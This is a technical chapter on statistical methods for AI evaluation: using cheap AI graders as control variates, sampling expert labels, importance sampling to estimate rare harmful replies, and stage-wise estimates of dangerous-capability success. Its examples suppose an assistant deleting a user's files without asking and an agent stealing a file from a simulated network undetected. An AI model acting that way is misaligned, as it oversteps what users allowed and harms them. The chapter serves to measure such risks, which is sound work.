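The basic form does not reduce variance when the correlation between cheap and expensive scores is 0.5, and it increases variance when the correlation is lower. This holds even with unlimited cheap grading.

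### Why the expert sample has to be random

The grader's bias cancels only if the experts see a representative sample of its mistakes. Suppose the evaluator asks them to check 100 runs that the grader passed, to catch false passes. About 17 of these would fail, so the average gap would be −17 points and the estimate 47%, more than 9 points too low. The calculation would apply the same 17-point reduction to the runs that the grader failed, although the grader was slightly too harsh on those. Grading only the runs that users complained about, or that experts found interesting, causes the same kind of error.

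Medical statisticians faced this problem decades ago, when they used measurements such as the peak level of an enzyme in the blood as surrogates for damage to the heart muscle. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) connects that work with prediction-powered inference. The standard surrogate method assumes that every case has the same chance of receiving the expensive measurement, whatever its result. The paper also replaces the raw cheap score with a learned prediction of the true score, which helps when a grader gives only a pass or a fail, or when its errors differ between groups.

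Scores based on partial progress need the same safeguard. *EarlyEval* (2026) trains two classifiers on the recorded runs of other agents and stops a new run once either success or failure seems nearly certain. On one benchmark, the resulting ranking of 16 agents had a rank correlation of 0.991 with the ranking from full runs. But a ranking can be accurate even if every score is too high. An evaluator who needs the success rate itself could let a random subset of the stopped runs continue to the end, then add the average gap between their actual and predicted outcomes to the predicted success rate of all the stopped runs.

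The correlation also depends on who the human raters are. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), one AI judge's scores for 1,600 summaries had a correlation of 0.55 with a panel of three experts and 0.04 with a panel of five crowdworkers. The share of labels saved is the square of the correlation, which is 30% for the experts and almost zero for the crowdworkers. The experts had also reviewed their ratings in a second round, so the difference may come from the procedure rather than the experts' skill.

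### Head-to-head comparisons

Developers often compare two chatbots by asking people which answer they prefer. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, used AI preferences as a control variate for these votes. They tested the method on 33,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and about 3,400 from MT-Bench, and averaged the savings in human votes over pairs of models with at least 100 votes.

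| AI grader | Votes saved, Chatbot Arena | Votes saved, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |

Skywork-8B is a small model trained to score answers. For each chatbot under test, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it only on votes about the other chatbots, so the saving should carry over to newly released models. Even the largest saving, 24.8%, implies a correlation of only about 0.5.

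The saving equals ρ² when cheap grades are plentiful. Zhou and colleagues repeated each evaluation 1,000 times on resampled votes, and the errors matched this prediction closely. A small pilot can therefore show whether a grader is worth using. Estimating λ from the same votes introduces a slight bias, which was negligible in these tests.

When experts score each system separately, the evaluator can apply the estimator to the difference between two systems' scores on each task. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026), the fraction of expert annotation this saves is the squared correlation between the AI grader's differences and the experts' differences. This can be far lower than the correlation between their scores. An AI grader and an expert may agree about which tasks are hard, and so give similar scores, but disagree about which system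 did better on each one. The sign of the correlation does not matter, because a grader that reliably prefers the worse answer is as informative as one that reliably prefers the better answer.

### Comparative signals in mathematics

A model that cannot solve a problem may still be able to tell which of two solutions is better. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, use these judgements as a control variate. For each problem:

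1. The model under test gives its own answer, which the evaluator marks right or wrong.
2. Other models write pairs of solutions, and the model under test chooses the better one in each pair.
3. A fixed language model predicts from one such comparison how likely the model's own answer is to be right. It makes the same prediction from ten further comparisons.
4. The corrected score is the mark minus the first prediction plus the average of the other ten.

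Dong and colleagues tested ten models on 50 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and compared the estimates with the scores on all 198. When GPT-5 mini wrote the solutions, the average error fell from 5.2 points to 2.3. With 15 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the estimates improved for eight of the ten models. The experiments did not measure how many labels the method would save.

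Gains this large are hard to explain from how the method works. The correction averages to zero on any one question, so it cannot compensate for drawing 50 easy questions. It can reduce only the run variance, and only if the comparison is correlated with the random variation in that particular answer. If the answer and the comparison come from separate calls to the model, they vary independently. Yet for four of the five models, the method came closer to the full score than did an average of 12 answers per question, which already removes most of the run variance. Five models and 50 questions are too few to rule out coincidence.

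### Estimates by condition

An overall score can hide a weakness in one kind of task, but splitting a small set of expert grades by difficulty or subject leaves few in each group. In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) apply a separate correction under each condition, also using data from neighbouring conditions where the conditions have a natural order. They combine six auxiliary signals: an AI judge's average score, the results of comparisons with three other models, the model's stated confidence, and how much the judge's scores vary when its instructions are reworded.

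Claude Opus 4.6 judged three weaker models on eight benchmarks of 500 questions each, and the method was given the correct marks for 50, 100 or 200 of the questions. It reduced the mean squared error of the accuracy profile by a factor of 5.5 on average, and it outperformed every alternative in all 72 combinations of model, benchmark and sample size. Using one set of coefficients for all conditions reduced the error by a factor of 1.6, and using the judge's score alone reduced it by a factor of 1.05.

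The factor of 5.5 applies only to claims about those 500 questions. For a claim about similar questions in general, the gain cannot exceed the total number of questions divided by the number marked, which is 2.5 when 200 of the 500 are marked. The paper's formula gives gains for such a claim of roughly 3.7 with 50 questions marked and 2.0 with 200.

### Choosing which runs experts grade

Experts' time is most useful on runs where the grader is likely to be wrong. Evaluators can favor those runs without causing bias if every run has a known, nonzero chance π of selection and they divide each observed gap by π. For example, they multiply the gap by five for a run that had a 20% chance of selection.

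Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the cheapest policy for a given precision. If every run has the same chance of selection, the best chance is

π = √(r × D/(Var(y) − D)),

where r is the cost of a cheap grade divided by the cost of an expert one, and D is the mean squared difference between the two grades. In the example at the start of this section, D is 0.14 and Var(y) is 0.24. If an expert grade costs 100 times as much as a cheap one, experts should grade about 12% of the runs. As D approaches Var(y) the formula reaches 1, and the evaluator should drop the AI grader altogether.

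If the grader's reliability varies across runs, each run's chance of being checked should be proportional to the square root of the grader's expected squared error on that run, up to a maximum of 1. If the grader is wrong on 16% of difficult runs and 1% of easy ones, the difficult runs should be checked four times as often.

In a test on 1,073 Chatbot Arena comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, this policy needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate the win rate with a typical error of 5 points. The expensive rater was the majority verdict of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash judgements, and the cheap one was a small Gemma model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. The result is therefore evidence about saving on a costly AI grader, and little can be concluded from it about human experts. On a set of question-answering results with human labels, the policy also beat grading everything by hand,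 but it was hardly better than checking at a fixed rate. The confidence of Gemma and the other cheap graders was a poor guide to when they were wrong.

Liu, Zou and colleagues found in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) that a much simpler design captures most of the benefit. They sorted items into ten bins by AI score, had people label the same proportion of each bin, and averaged the human labels, weighting each bin by its size. Adding the best fixed correction reduced the squared error by only another 1 to 5% in the main tests, because binning had already used most of the information in the scores. In the running example, the evaluator would send experts 64 runs that the grader passed and 36 that it failed, and report the average of the experts' labels.

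More elaborate designs had mixed results. Using a pilot to decide how to allocate the remaining labels reduced the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94% of the time. The same approach helped in just one of eight tests on human preferences. Some graders were confident about items on which people's verdicts varied widely, so the design assigned those items too few labels. Leaderboards that use earlier votes to choose the next pair of models need further corrections, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops.

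### The limit on what a weaker grader can save

Evaluators would most like to save expert labels on the newest models, which may be better than any available grader. Dorner and colleagues prove that a pass-or-fail grader saves at most half the labels in this case. No unbiased estimator that draws its expert sample uniformly at random can beat the tuned form above, so the grader can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). If the grader agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds, then ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 and this factor is at most 2.

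For example, suppose a model succeeds on 90% of tasks and the grader's verdicts are 90% accurate. In the best case, the grader catches every failure and rejects 20% of runs, half of which are actually successes. The variance its verdicts leave unexplained is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 originally, a reduction of 44%. In the worst case, all of the grader's errors are missed failures. It then passes every run, so its verdicts don't reduce the variance at all, even though they agree with the experts 90% of the time.

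The limit rises in proportion to the grader's accuracy. A grader that makes half as many errors as the model can at most quadruple the value of each label. A grader can be this accurate when checking the work is easier than doing it, for example when it has a reference solution or can run a test that the agent could not. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to graders that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered estimators. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible gain from pass-or-fail grading was less than a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With probabilities, the possible gain also slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the 70B version of Llama 3.

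Later results are compatible with the limit. Zhou and colleagues saved at most 24.8% with human votes, well below the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues saved 60%, but they did not sample uniformly, and their cheap grader was trained to imitate the expensive one. Zhang and colleagues exceeded a factor of two, but with a judge far stronger than the models it graded. None of these experiments combined a weaker grader with human labels and saved more than half.

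The theorem also holds with passes and failures exchanged, which makes it stricter for difficult tasks. If an agent succeeds on 5% of runs, a grader that is wrong on 5% or more of those runs cannot reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. Many dangerous-capability evaluations have success rates this low.

### Earlier performance in trials with people

The same technique can sharpen randomised trials of whether AI helps people with their work. Here the control variate is each person's performance before the trial. Since chance decides who gets the AI, the two groups' earlier scores have the same expected average, and the evaluator can subtract any difference that arises by luck:

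effect = (ȳ(AI) − ȳ(control)) − λ(x̄(AI) − x̄(control)),

where y is the score in the trial and x the earlier score. Deng and colleagues proposed this use of earlier data for online experiments in 2013, and statisticians know the general method as covariate adjustment.

Suppose a trial has 100 people, 50 in each group, and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The AI group scores 6 points higher, with a standard error of 4.0, so the 95% interval runs from −1.8 to 13.8. The AI group had scored 2 points lower on an earlier test, whose scores have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.7 with the trial scores. Adjusting for the earlier scores gives an effect of 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 7.4 points, with a standard error of 2.9 and an interval from 1.8 to 13.0. A trial without the earlier scores would need nearly 200 people for the same precision.

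The covariate can also describe the task. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, software developers estimated how long each task would take, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. Such estimates can account for much of the variation between short and long tasks.

Evaluators have to measure the covariate before assigning people to groups, because adjusting for something the AI can change, such as the number of drafts a person writes, may remove part of the effect they want to measure. They should also choose the covariate before seeing the results, since trying several and reporting the most favourable one brings back the problem of multiple comparisons.

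## Importance sampling for rare behaviour

Suppose a model writes something harmful in 1 reply out of 10,000, and an evaluator wants to measure that rate by collecting replies and counting. With n independent replies and a true probability μ, the standard error as a fraction of μ is

√((1 − μ)/(nμ)) ≈ 1/√(nμ).

Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 harmful replies, and therefore about a million replies in total. For a probability of one in a billion, it requires 100 billion. Smaller samples often contain no harmful replies. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 37% of samples of 10,000 replies contain none. Such low rates still matter, because a service that answers a billion messages a day would show a one-in-a-million behaviour about 1,000 times a day.

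Importance sampling greatly reduces the number of replies an evaluator must sample to estimate the probability of a rare behaviour. The evaluator draws replies from a different distribution, called the proposal distribution, in which the behaviour is common, and then reweights them to estimate its probability under the original distribution.

### Reweighting the samples

Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives reply x, and let h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. The probability of harmful behaviour is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible replies. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x), the probability of the same reply under the proposal distribution, gives

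μ = Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The last expression is an average over replies drawn from q. The evaluator can therefore draw n replies from q, give each one the weight w = p/q, and calculate

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ).

If the proposal distribution makes a harmful reply 1,000 times as likely, that reply gets a thousandth of the weight in the estimate. Evaluators who send some runs to experts more often than others make the same correction by weighting each run by the inverse of its chance of selection.

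The estimator is unbiased if q covers every relevant outcome, meaning that q(x) is above zero for every harmful reply the model could give. The ideal proposal distribution is

q*(x) = p(x)h(x)/μ,

which produces only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight then equals μ, so a single sample gives the exact answer. No one can use this proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown μ, but a good proposal comes close to it.

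### A ruinous weight

Suppose an assistant should ask before deleting a user's files, but 1 time in 10,000 it deletes them without asking. In 80% of these cases it runs a delete command (route A), and in the other 20% it overwrites the files with empty ones (route B). The table compares ordinary sampling with three proposals.

| Sampling from | Chance of A | Chance of B | Weight of A | Weight of B | Samples for a 10% standard error |
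|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00008 | 0.00002 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Balanced proposal | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 100 |
| Lopsided proposal | 0.4999 | 0.0001 | 0.00016 | 0.2 | 40,000 |
| Very lopsided proposal | 0.499999 | 0.000001 | 0.00016 | 20 | 4,000,000 |

All three proposals delete files half the time. The balanced one keeps the original proportions of A and B, and 100 samples from it give as precise an estimate as a million from the original model. With the lopsided one, 99% of experiments with 100 samples contain no case of route B and give an estimate of about 0.00008, which is a fifth too low. In the remaining 1%, a single case of B with its weight of 0.2 raises the estimate to about 21 times the true value. The average over many experiments is still correct, but almost no individual experiment comes close to it. The last proposal makes B rarer than in the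 original model and needs four times as many samples as sampling from that model directly. A proposal that never took route B would give 0.00008 however many samples the evaluator drew.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two causes of error. The variance of a single weighted sample, divided by μ², is

(1 − r)/r + D/r,

where r is the share of the proposal's replies that show the behaviour, and D measures how far its mix of such replies departs from the original mix. Here r is 0.5, so the first term is 1 for all three proposals. D is zero for the balanced proposal and about 200 for the lopsided one, so the totals are 1 and about 400. Once a proposal shows the behaviour half the time, making it still more frequent gains little, while getting the mix wrong can cost a factor of hundreds.

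A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would carry the same information:

ESS = (Σw)²/Σw².

Fifty harmful replies with equal weights have an effective sample size of 50. If one of them came by route B under the lopsided proposal, its weight would be so much larger than the others that the effective sample size would fall to 1.1. But in the 99% of experiments where B never appears, all the observed weights are equal and the effective sample size is about 50. Yang and colleagues warn that a high effective sample size cannot show that the proposal covers everything, although a low one does indicate a problem.

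### Harmful replies from five open models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks, and a small language model judged each reply.

They first compared testing one reply per request with testing 10,000. When the models always chose the most likely next token, four of the five gave a harmful reply to at most 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply ranged from 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both scored 1.6% in the first test, but 74.0% and 63.9% respectively in the second.

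Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, with a variant of each model that was more prone to the behaviour as the proposal. They chose each variant's settings using a tenth of the requests, then drew 1,000 samples from it for every request. Most of the resulting estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The researchers estimated that this method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

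This check is weakest for the rarest behaviour. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, then 10,000 ordinary samples contain about ten harmful replies, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. At 1 in 10,000, the reference value is typically based on one harmful reply or none. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose reference value was zero, so for Olmo-3-7B the comparison covers only about 56 of the 313 requests. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 enters the comparison only if a harmful reply appears in the sample, and its reference value is then at least ten times too high. The study gives good evidence for a saving at probabilities of about 1 in 1,000 and above, but much less evidence far below that.

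Judge errors also limit the accuracy of the estimate. Importance sampling estimates how often the judge would flag a reply, and when the behaviour is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. If a judge catches every real case but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will appear as about 11 in 10,000. Changing the proposal distribution cannot correct this error.

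Because these estimates needed less computation, it was also possible to study how the wording of a request affects the probability of a harmful reply. Another model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. The first figure is too small to confirm by ordinary sampling, and the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high. However, ordinary sampling did find harmful replies sooner with the wordings that had the highest estimates.

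A single request is therefore a poor guide to risk in deployment. Angell and colleagues instead treat the estimated probabilities as a sample from a population of requests. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose probability of a harmful reply is at most τ, then the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if one request in 1,000 exceeds τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests will exceed it. Predictions from 30% of the reworded requests matched the results for the other 70% well. But the split was random, so nearly every original request had rewordings in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the risk from new requests.

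### Proposals for much rarer events

Yang and colleagues, at Columbia Business School, tested their method on probabilities as low as one in a billion. The method improves the proposal over many rounds, using a separate signal that rises as a reply gets closer to the event, and monitors the effective sample size. It requires the model's weights, a rule for deciding whether the event occurred, and a suitable signal, but no existing examples of the behaviour.

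Checking such an estimate by counting would take about 100 billion replies, so Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could find another way. Most consisted of a particular token appearing somewhere in a reply of up to 50 tokens. At every step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Along an ordinary reply, the evaluator can add up the probabilities of the chosen token v until it first appears:

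Σ p(v at step t, given the reply so far) × [1 if v has not yet appeared, otherwise 0].

The average of this sum over ordinary replies is exactly the probability that v appears. Every reply contributes to the estimate, even if it doesn't contain v. For the rarest events, the reference values had standard errors of about 1%.

The experiments covered more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. For tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the proposal. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is precise enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million, but not to tell whether a safety measure has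 halved the risk. The signals in these tests were also unusually informative, and a good signal would be harder to find for an event such as "the agent deletes important data".

### Weighted ensemble sampling

A method from molecular simulation does without a second model. In October 2026 Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted it to text. It works as follows:

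1. Start N replies from the original model, each with weight 1/N.
2. Pause after a few tokens and group the partial replies by how likely they seem to end in the rare event.
3. Within each group, copy some partial replies and drop others at random, so that every group ends up with about the same number.
4. Divide each group's total weight equally among its members, and let the model continue all of them.
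5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the replies are complete, then add up the weights of those that show the event.

Suppose 4 of 100 partial replies look suspicious. Regrouping gives 50 suspicious replies with a weight of 0.04/50 = 0.0008 each, and 50 ordinary ones with a weight of 0.96/50 = 0.0192 each. If five suspicious replies and no ordinary ones end in the event, the estimate is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4%. Poor groups increase the variance, but the estimator is unbiased however the evaluator forms them, just as a corrected poker result is unbiased even when the value function is poor.

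The main test used a small model that writes children's stories and a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The method was 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling with the best grouping, which used the model's internal activity early in the reply and a toxicity score later. It was 0.38 times as efficient when grouping used the toxicity score throughout, and 0.18 times as efficient when grouping was random. A roughly twofold gain in efficiency is modest for a method designed for rare events, and an evaluator who chooses the groups badly would do better to use ordinary sampling.

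Liu and colleagues also compare each method's average over 40 runs with a reference value. The average was off by 1 to 4% for the better versions of their method and by 35% for their rerun of the method by Angell and colleagues. These differences are within the noise, because the reference value comes from only 13 toxic stories among about a million, and even for the best version the average over 40 runs has a standard error of about 25%.

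On Llama-3.1-8B, using three categories of StrongREJECT requests, the errors were 14 to 26% for the weighted ensemble and 31 to 129% for the rerun. In two of the categories, however, the rerun's proposal produced harmful replies less often than the original model did (2.3% against 2.6%, and 1.9% against 3.8%). A proposal that makes the behaviour rarer cannot be expected to help, so the comparison is weak evidence about how a well-tuned one would perform. Ordinary sampling is also adequate at these rates, since the same number of replies (1,024) would give relative standard errors of 19% and 16%.

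The weighted ensemble's advantage is clearest when the definition of harm changes after the experiment. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples. At the lowest threshold, the weighted ensemble had errors between 1 and 14%, while two proposal-based methods had errors of about 60%. The proposals in those two methods had concentrated on the most toxic stories and seldom produced the milder ones that now counted as harmful.

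To use this method, evaluators need to be able to pause, copy and continue partial replies. For the best groupings, they also need access to the model's internal activity, which they don't have with closed models.

### Rare inputs and black-box models

The methods so far keep the prompt fixed and look for rare replies. An evaluator can also estimate how often a randomly chosen prompt leads to a particular output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is an early study of this problem. It estimates the probability that a random input leads to a given token, using transformers of one, two and four layers that always choose the most likely next token. The evaluator had to know the exact probability of every input and have access to the model's internals. Reference values came from more than four billion inputs per distribution, and the target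 probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

With 65,536 uses of the model, importance sampling, which searches for suitable inputs and reweights them, gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Both did better than random sampling. However, importance sampling has to find examples of the event. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, where any given output has a known, tiny probability but finding an input that produces it is practically impossible.

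Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that input search often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Their own method searches over internal activity instead of texts. The best method depended on how they penalised errors. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, their method beat Wu and Hilton's extrapolation on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the extrapolation could win, because it tended to overestimate. Evaluators of dangerous behaviour may prefer an estimate that errs on the high side, but they should choose the penalty before comparing methods.

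Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only prompts and replies, so their method also works on closed models. It approaches a rare event through a series of less extreme ones. In one test, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 6,000 tokens. They sent 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth with the longest replies, which had at least 492 tokens. From these prompts they generated similar ones that also passed 492 tokens, again kept the top tenth, and repeated the process. The cut-offs rose to 1,022 and then 2,243 tokens. In the last set, 23.3% of replies reached 6,000, so the estimate was

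0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233.

Eshra and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often ten open models, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce overlong or repetitive output. Each estimate took between 200 and 3,700 replies. For the one that took 3,700, ordinary sampling with the same number of replies would have found fewer than one such output on average. In four configurations they also used ordinary sampling, and its results agreed with the averages of five repeated importance-sampling estimates. They do not claim that the method is accurate at much lower probabilities.

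These probabilities depend on how the prompts are generated. A mathematical rule turned random numbers into 40-token strings from the vocabulary of a small language model. Replacing that model with another changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The method can compare models on the same artificial prompts, but it does not estimate how often they fail in ordinary use.

### Why long agent runs are harder

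In a long run, the weight of the whole run is the product of the weights of its steps:

w = Π p(aₜ | history)/q(aₜ | history),

where aₜ is the token the agent writes at step t. Small differences between the model and the proposal therefore build up. Suppose the weight at each step averages 1 and typically varies by 5%, independently of the other steps. The share of samples that remains effective after L steps is then 1/1.0025ᴸ. It is 88% after 50 tokens, 8% after 1,000, and about one in 70 billion after 10,000. Agents often write far more than 10,000 tokens, and a reasoning model's hidden reasoning counts towards the total as well.

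The developer of a closed model could use importance sampling, but an outside evaluator usually could not, because developers often hide the token probabilities and do not let outsiders build a variant of the model to serve as the proposal.

If a tool or website responds to the same actions with the same probabilities under both p and q, those probabilities cancel in the ratio p/q, so the evaluator does not need to know them. They do not cancel if a live website changes between the two sets of runs. The proposal also cannot make a rare response to a given action more common. If an agent deletes a database only when a server times out at a particular moment, sampling from a more reckless variant of the agent will not make that timeout more frequent.

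One solution is to reweight only the starting conditions and leave the agent unchanged, so that each run has a single weight. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with agents that learned to drive a simulated car or keep a simulated human body standing. These are the only results in this section that concern agents, though the agents were not language models. The other studies measured single replies or single tokens.

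The evaluator needs the probability p of each starting condition and a rough prediction f of the probability that the agent fails from it. Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. The best proposal samples starting conditions in proportion to p√f instead of pf, because chance during the run also affects whether the agent fails. Suppose 1% of starting conditions are hard, with a failure rate of 1 in 100, and the rest are easy, with a rate of 1 in a million. About half the runs then start from each kind, and estimating the overall failure rate to within 10% takes about 39,000 runs instead of 990,000.

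In the experiments, estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, took 750 runs instead of 11,000 for driving (about 14 times fewer) and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the simulated body (about 34 times fewer). Finding just one failure took 198 times fewer runs for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the simulated body. These reductions were larger because a search needs to find only one route to failure, while a reliable estimate has to cover all the important ones.

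The same design could work for a closed language-model agent in a simulated environment, where the evaluator can choose the task and the faults in advance. It would not increase the rate of failures that come from the model's own random choices, and a predictor trained on weaker agents would give misleading predictions if the new agent failed in new ways.

### Failures of conduct and successes at hard tasks

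A rare harmful reply is usually one the model could easily write but seldom does. A variant more prone to such replies may well produce much the same ones, as a good proposal must. Rare success at a hard task is different. Suppose an agent breaks into a defended network once in 10,000 runs. A proposal that succeeds often would have to be a more capable agent, or the same agent with expert help. The stronger agent might use an elegant attack that the weaker one would almost never attempt, so those successes would have weights close to zero. The weaker agent's occasional success might come from a clumsy sequence of guesses that the stronger one almost never makes. Like route B, that sequence would have a huge weight and little chance of appearing in the sample.

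The two estimates also serve different purposes. For conduct, the evaluator wants the rate in ordinary use, so they must specify the prompts that users send. An attacker seeking a dangerous capability, however, can choose the prompts and try repeatedly. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

None of the studies above estimated an agent's success at a hard task. For such tasks, evaluators have instead split the task into stages or used expert best-of-N, a flawed form of reweighting in which an expert chooses among the model's suggestions at each step.

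## Estimating success on tasks that agents almost always fail

An agent that has failed a task ten times may be unable to do it, or it may succeed once in 20 attempts. At a success rate of 1 in 20, ten failures in a row occur 60% of the time. The difference matters in dangerous-capability evaluations because an attacker can keep trying. An evaluator who can do only a few runs can calculate how high the success rate might still be, or try to estimate it indirectly by testing the agent on parts of the task.

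### What a run of failures shows

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each of n independent runs, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Ten failures in ten attempts give an upper bound of 26% on the success rate, because any higher rate would produce ten failures less than 5% of the time. For a larger number of attempts n, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.

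| Failures in a row | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

For other confidence levels, the evaluator replaces 0.05 with the accepted chance of error α. At 97.5% confidence, ten failures give a bound of 31%. If some runs succeed, the exact bound is the success rate p at which the chance of that many successes or fewer is α. One success in ten runs gives a 95% upper bound of 39%.

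The formula also gives the number of failures needed to show that a success rate is below some value p₀: n = ln α/ln(1 − p₀), rounded up. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) applies it to the cancer drug cisplatin, which permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's success rate is below 1%, evaluators need 299 failures. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need 29,956, and few evaluators could run a task that lasts several hours that many times.

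Failures on several tasks are clustered by task, so ten failures at each of ten tasks provide less evidence than 100 independent failures. If the agent always solves some tasks of this kind and never solves the others, the upper bound on its success rate across such tasks is 26%, compared with 3% if all 100 failures were independent.

### Multiplying the success rates of stages

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to learn more from a small number of runs. The first is the milestone method. The evaluator divides the task into stages that the agent must complete in order, tests the agent several times from the start of each stage, and multiplies the success rates:

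P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

To test stage 3, the evaluator prepares an environment where stages 1 and 2 are already complete. The prepared state can come from a human-written solution or from an earlier run in which the agent passed those stages.

Suppose the task is to steal a file from a simulated company network, and the evaluator makes 100 runs at each of four stages.

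| Stage | Successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Break into a first machine | 50 |
| Obtain an administrator's password | 30 |
| Reach the file server | 20 |
| Copy the file out undetected | 10 |

The estimated success rate for the whole task is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.003, or 0.3%. With N runs per stage, the variance of the product divided by its square is approximately

Σ (1 − pᵢ)/(N × pᵢ) = (1 + 2.33 + 4 + 9)/100 = 0.163.

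The standard error is the square root of this, which is 40% of the estimate, or 0.12 percentage points. With 100 complete runs, the standard error would be 182% of the true rate, and 74% of such experiments would contain no successes.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that N runs at every stage never give a larger variance than N complete runs, provided that the probability of completing the task is the product of the stages' success probabilities. But N runs at each of four stages usually take more time than N complete runs, because most complete runs fail early. In the network example, a complete run attempts 1.68 stages on average. If all stages take equally long, the 400 stage runs take as much time as about 240 complete runs, and the milestone method's variance is about one-eighth of the variance from those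 240 runs. This advantage depends on the stages being hard, and it almost disappears when there are two stages that the agent passes 90% of the time.

Engineers use a closely related method called subset simulation to estimate how often a system fails. Eshra and colleagues' estimate of how often a model writes very long replies works in much the same way. In subset simulation, however, each stage starts from a sample of the states that passed the previous stage, in their natural proportions. A single human-written solution may be a much better or worse starting point than the states the agent reaches by itself.

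The simple product is zero if the agent never passes one of the stages, so Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n runs, the expected success rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Ten failures in ten runs give 1/12, and four such stages give (1/12)⁴, or 1 in 20,736.

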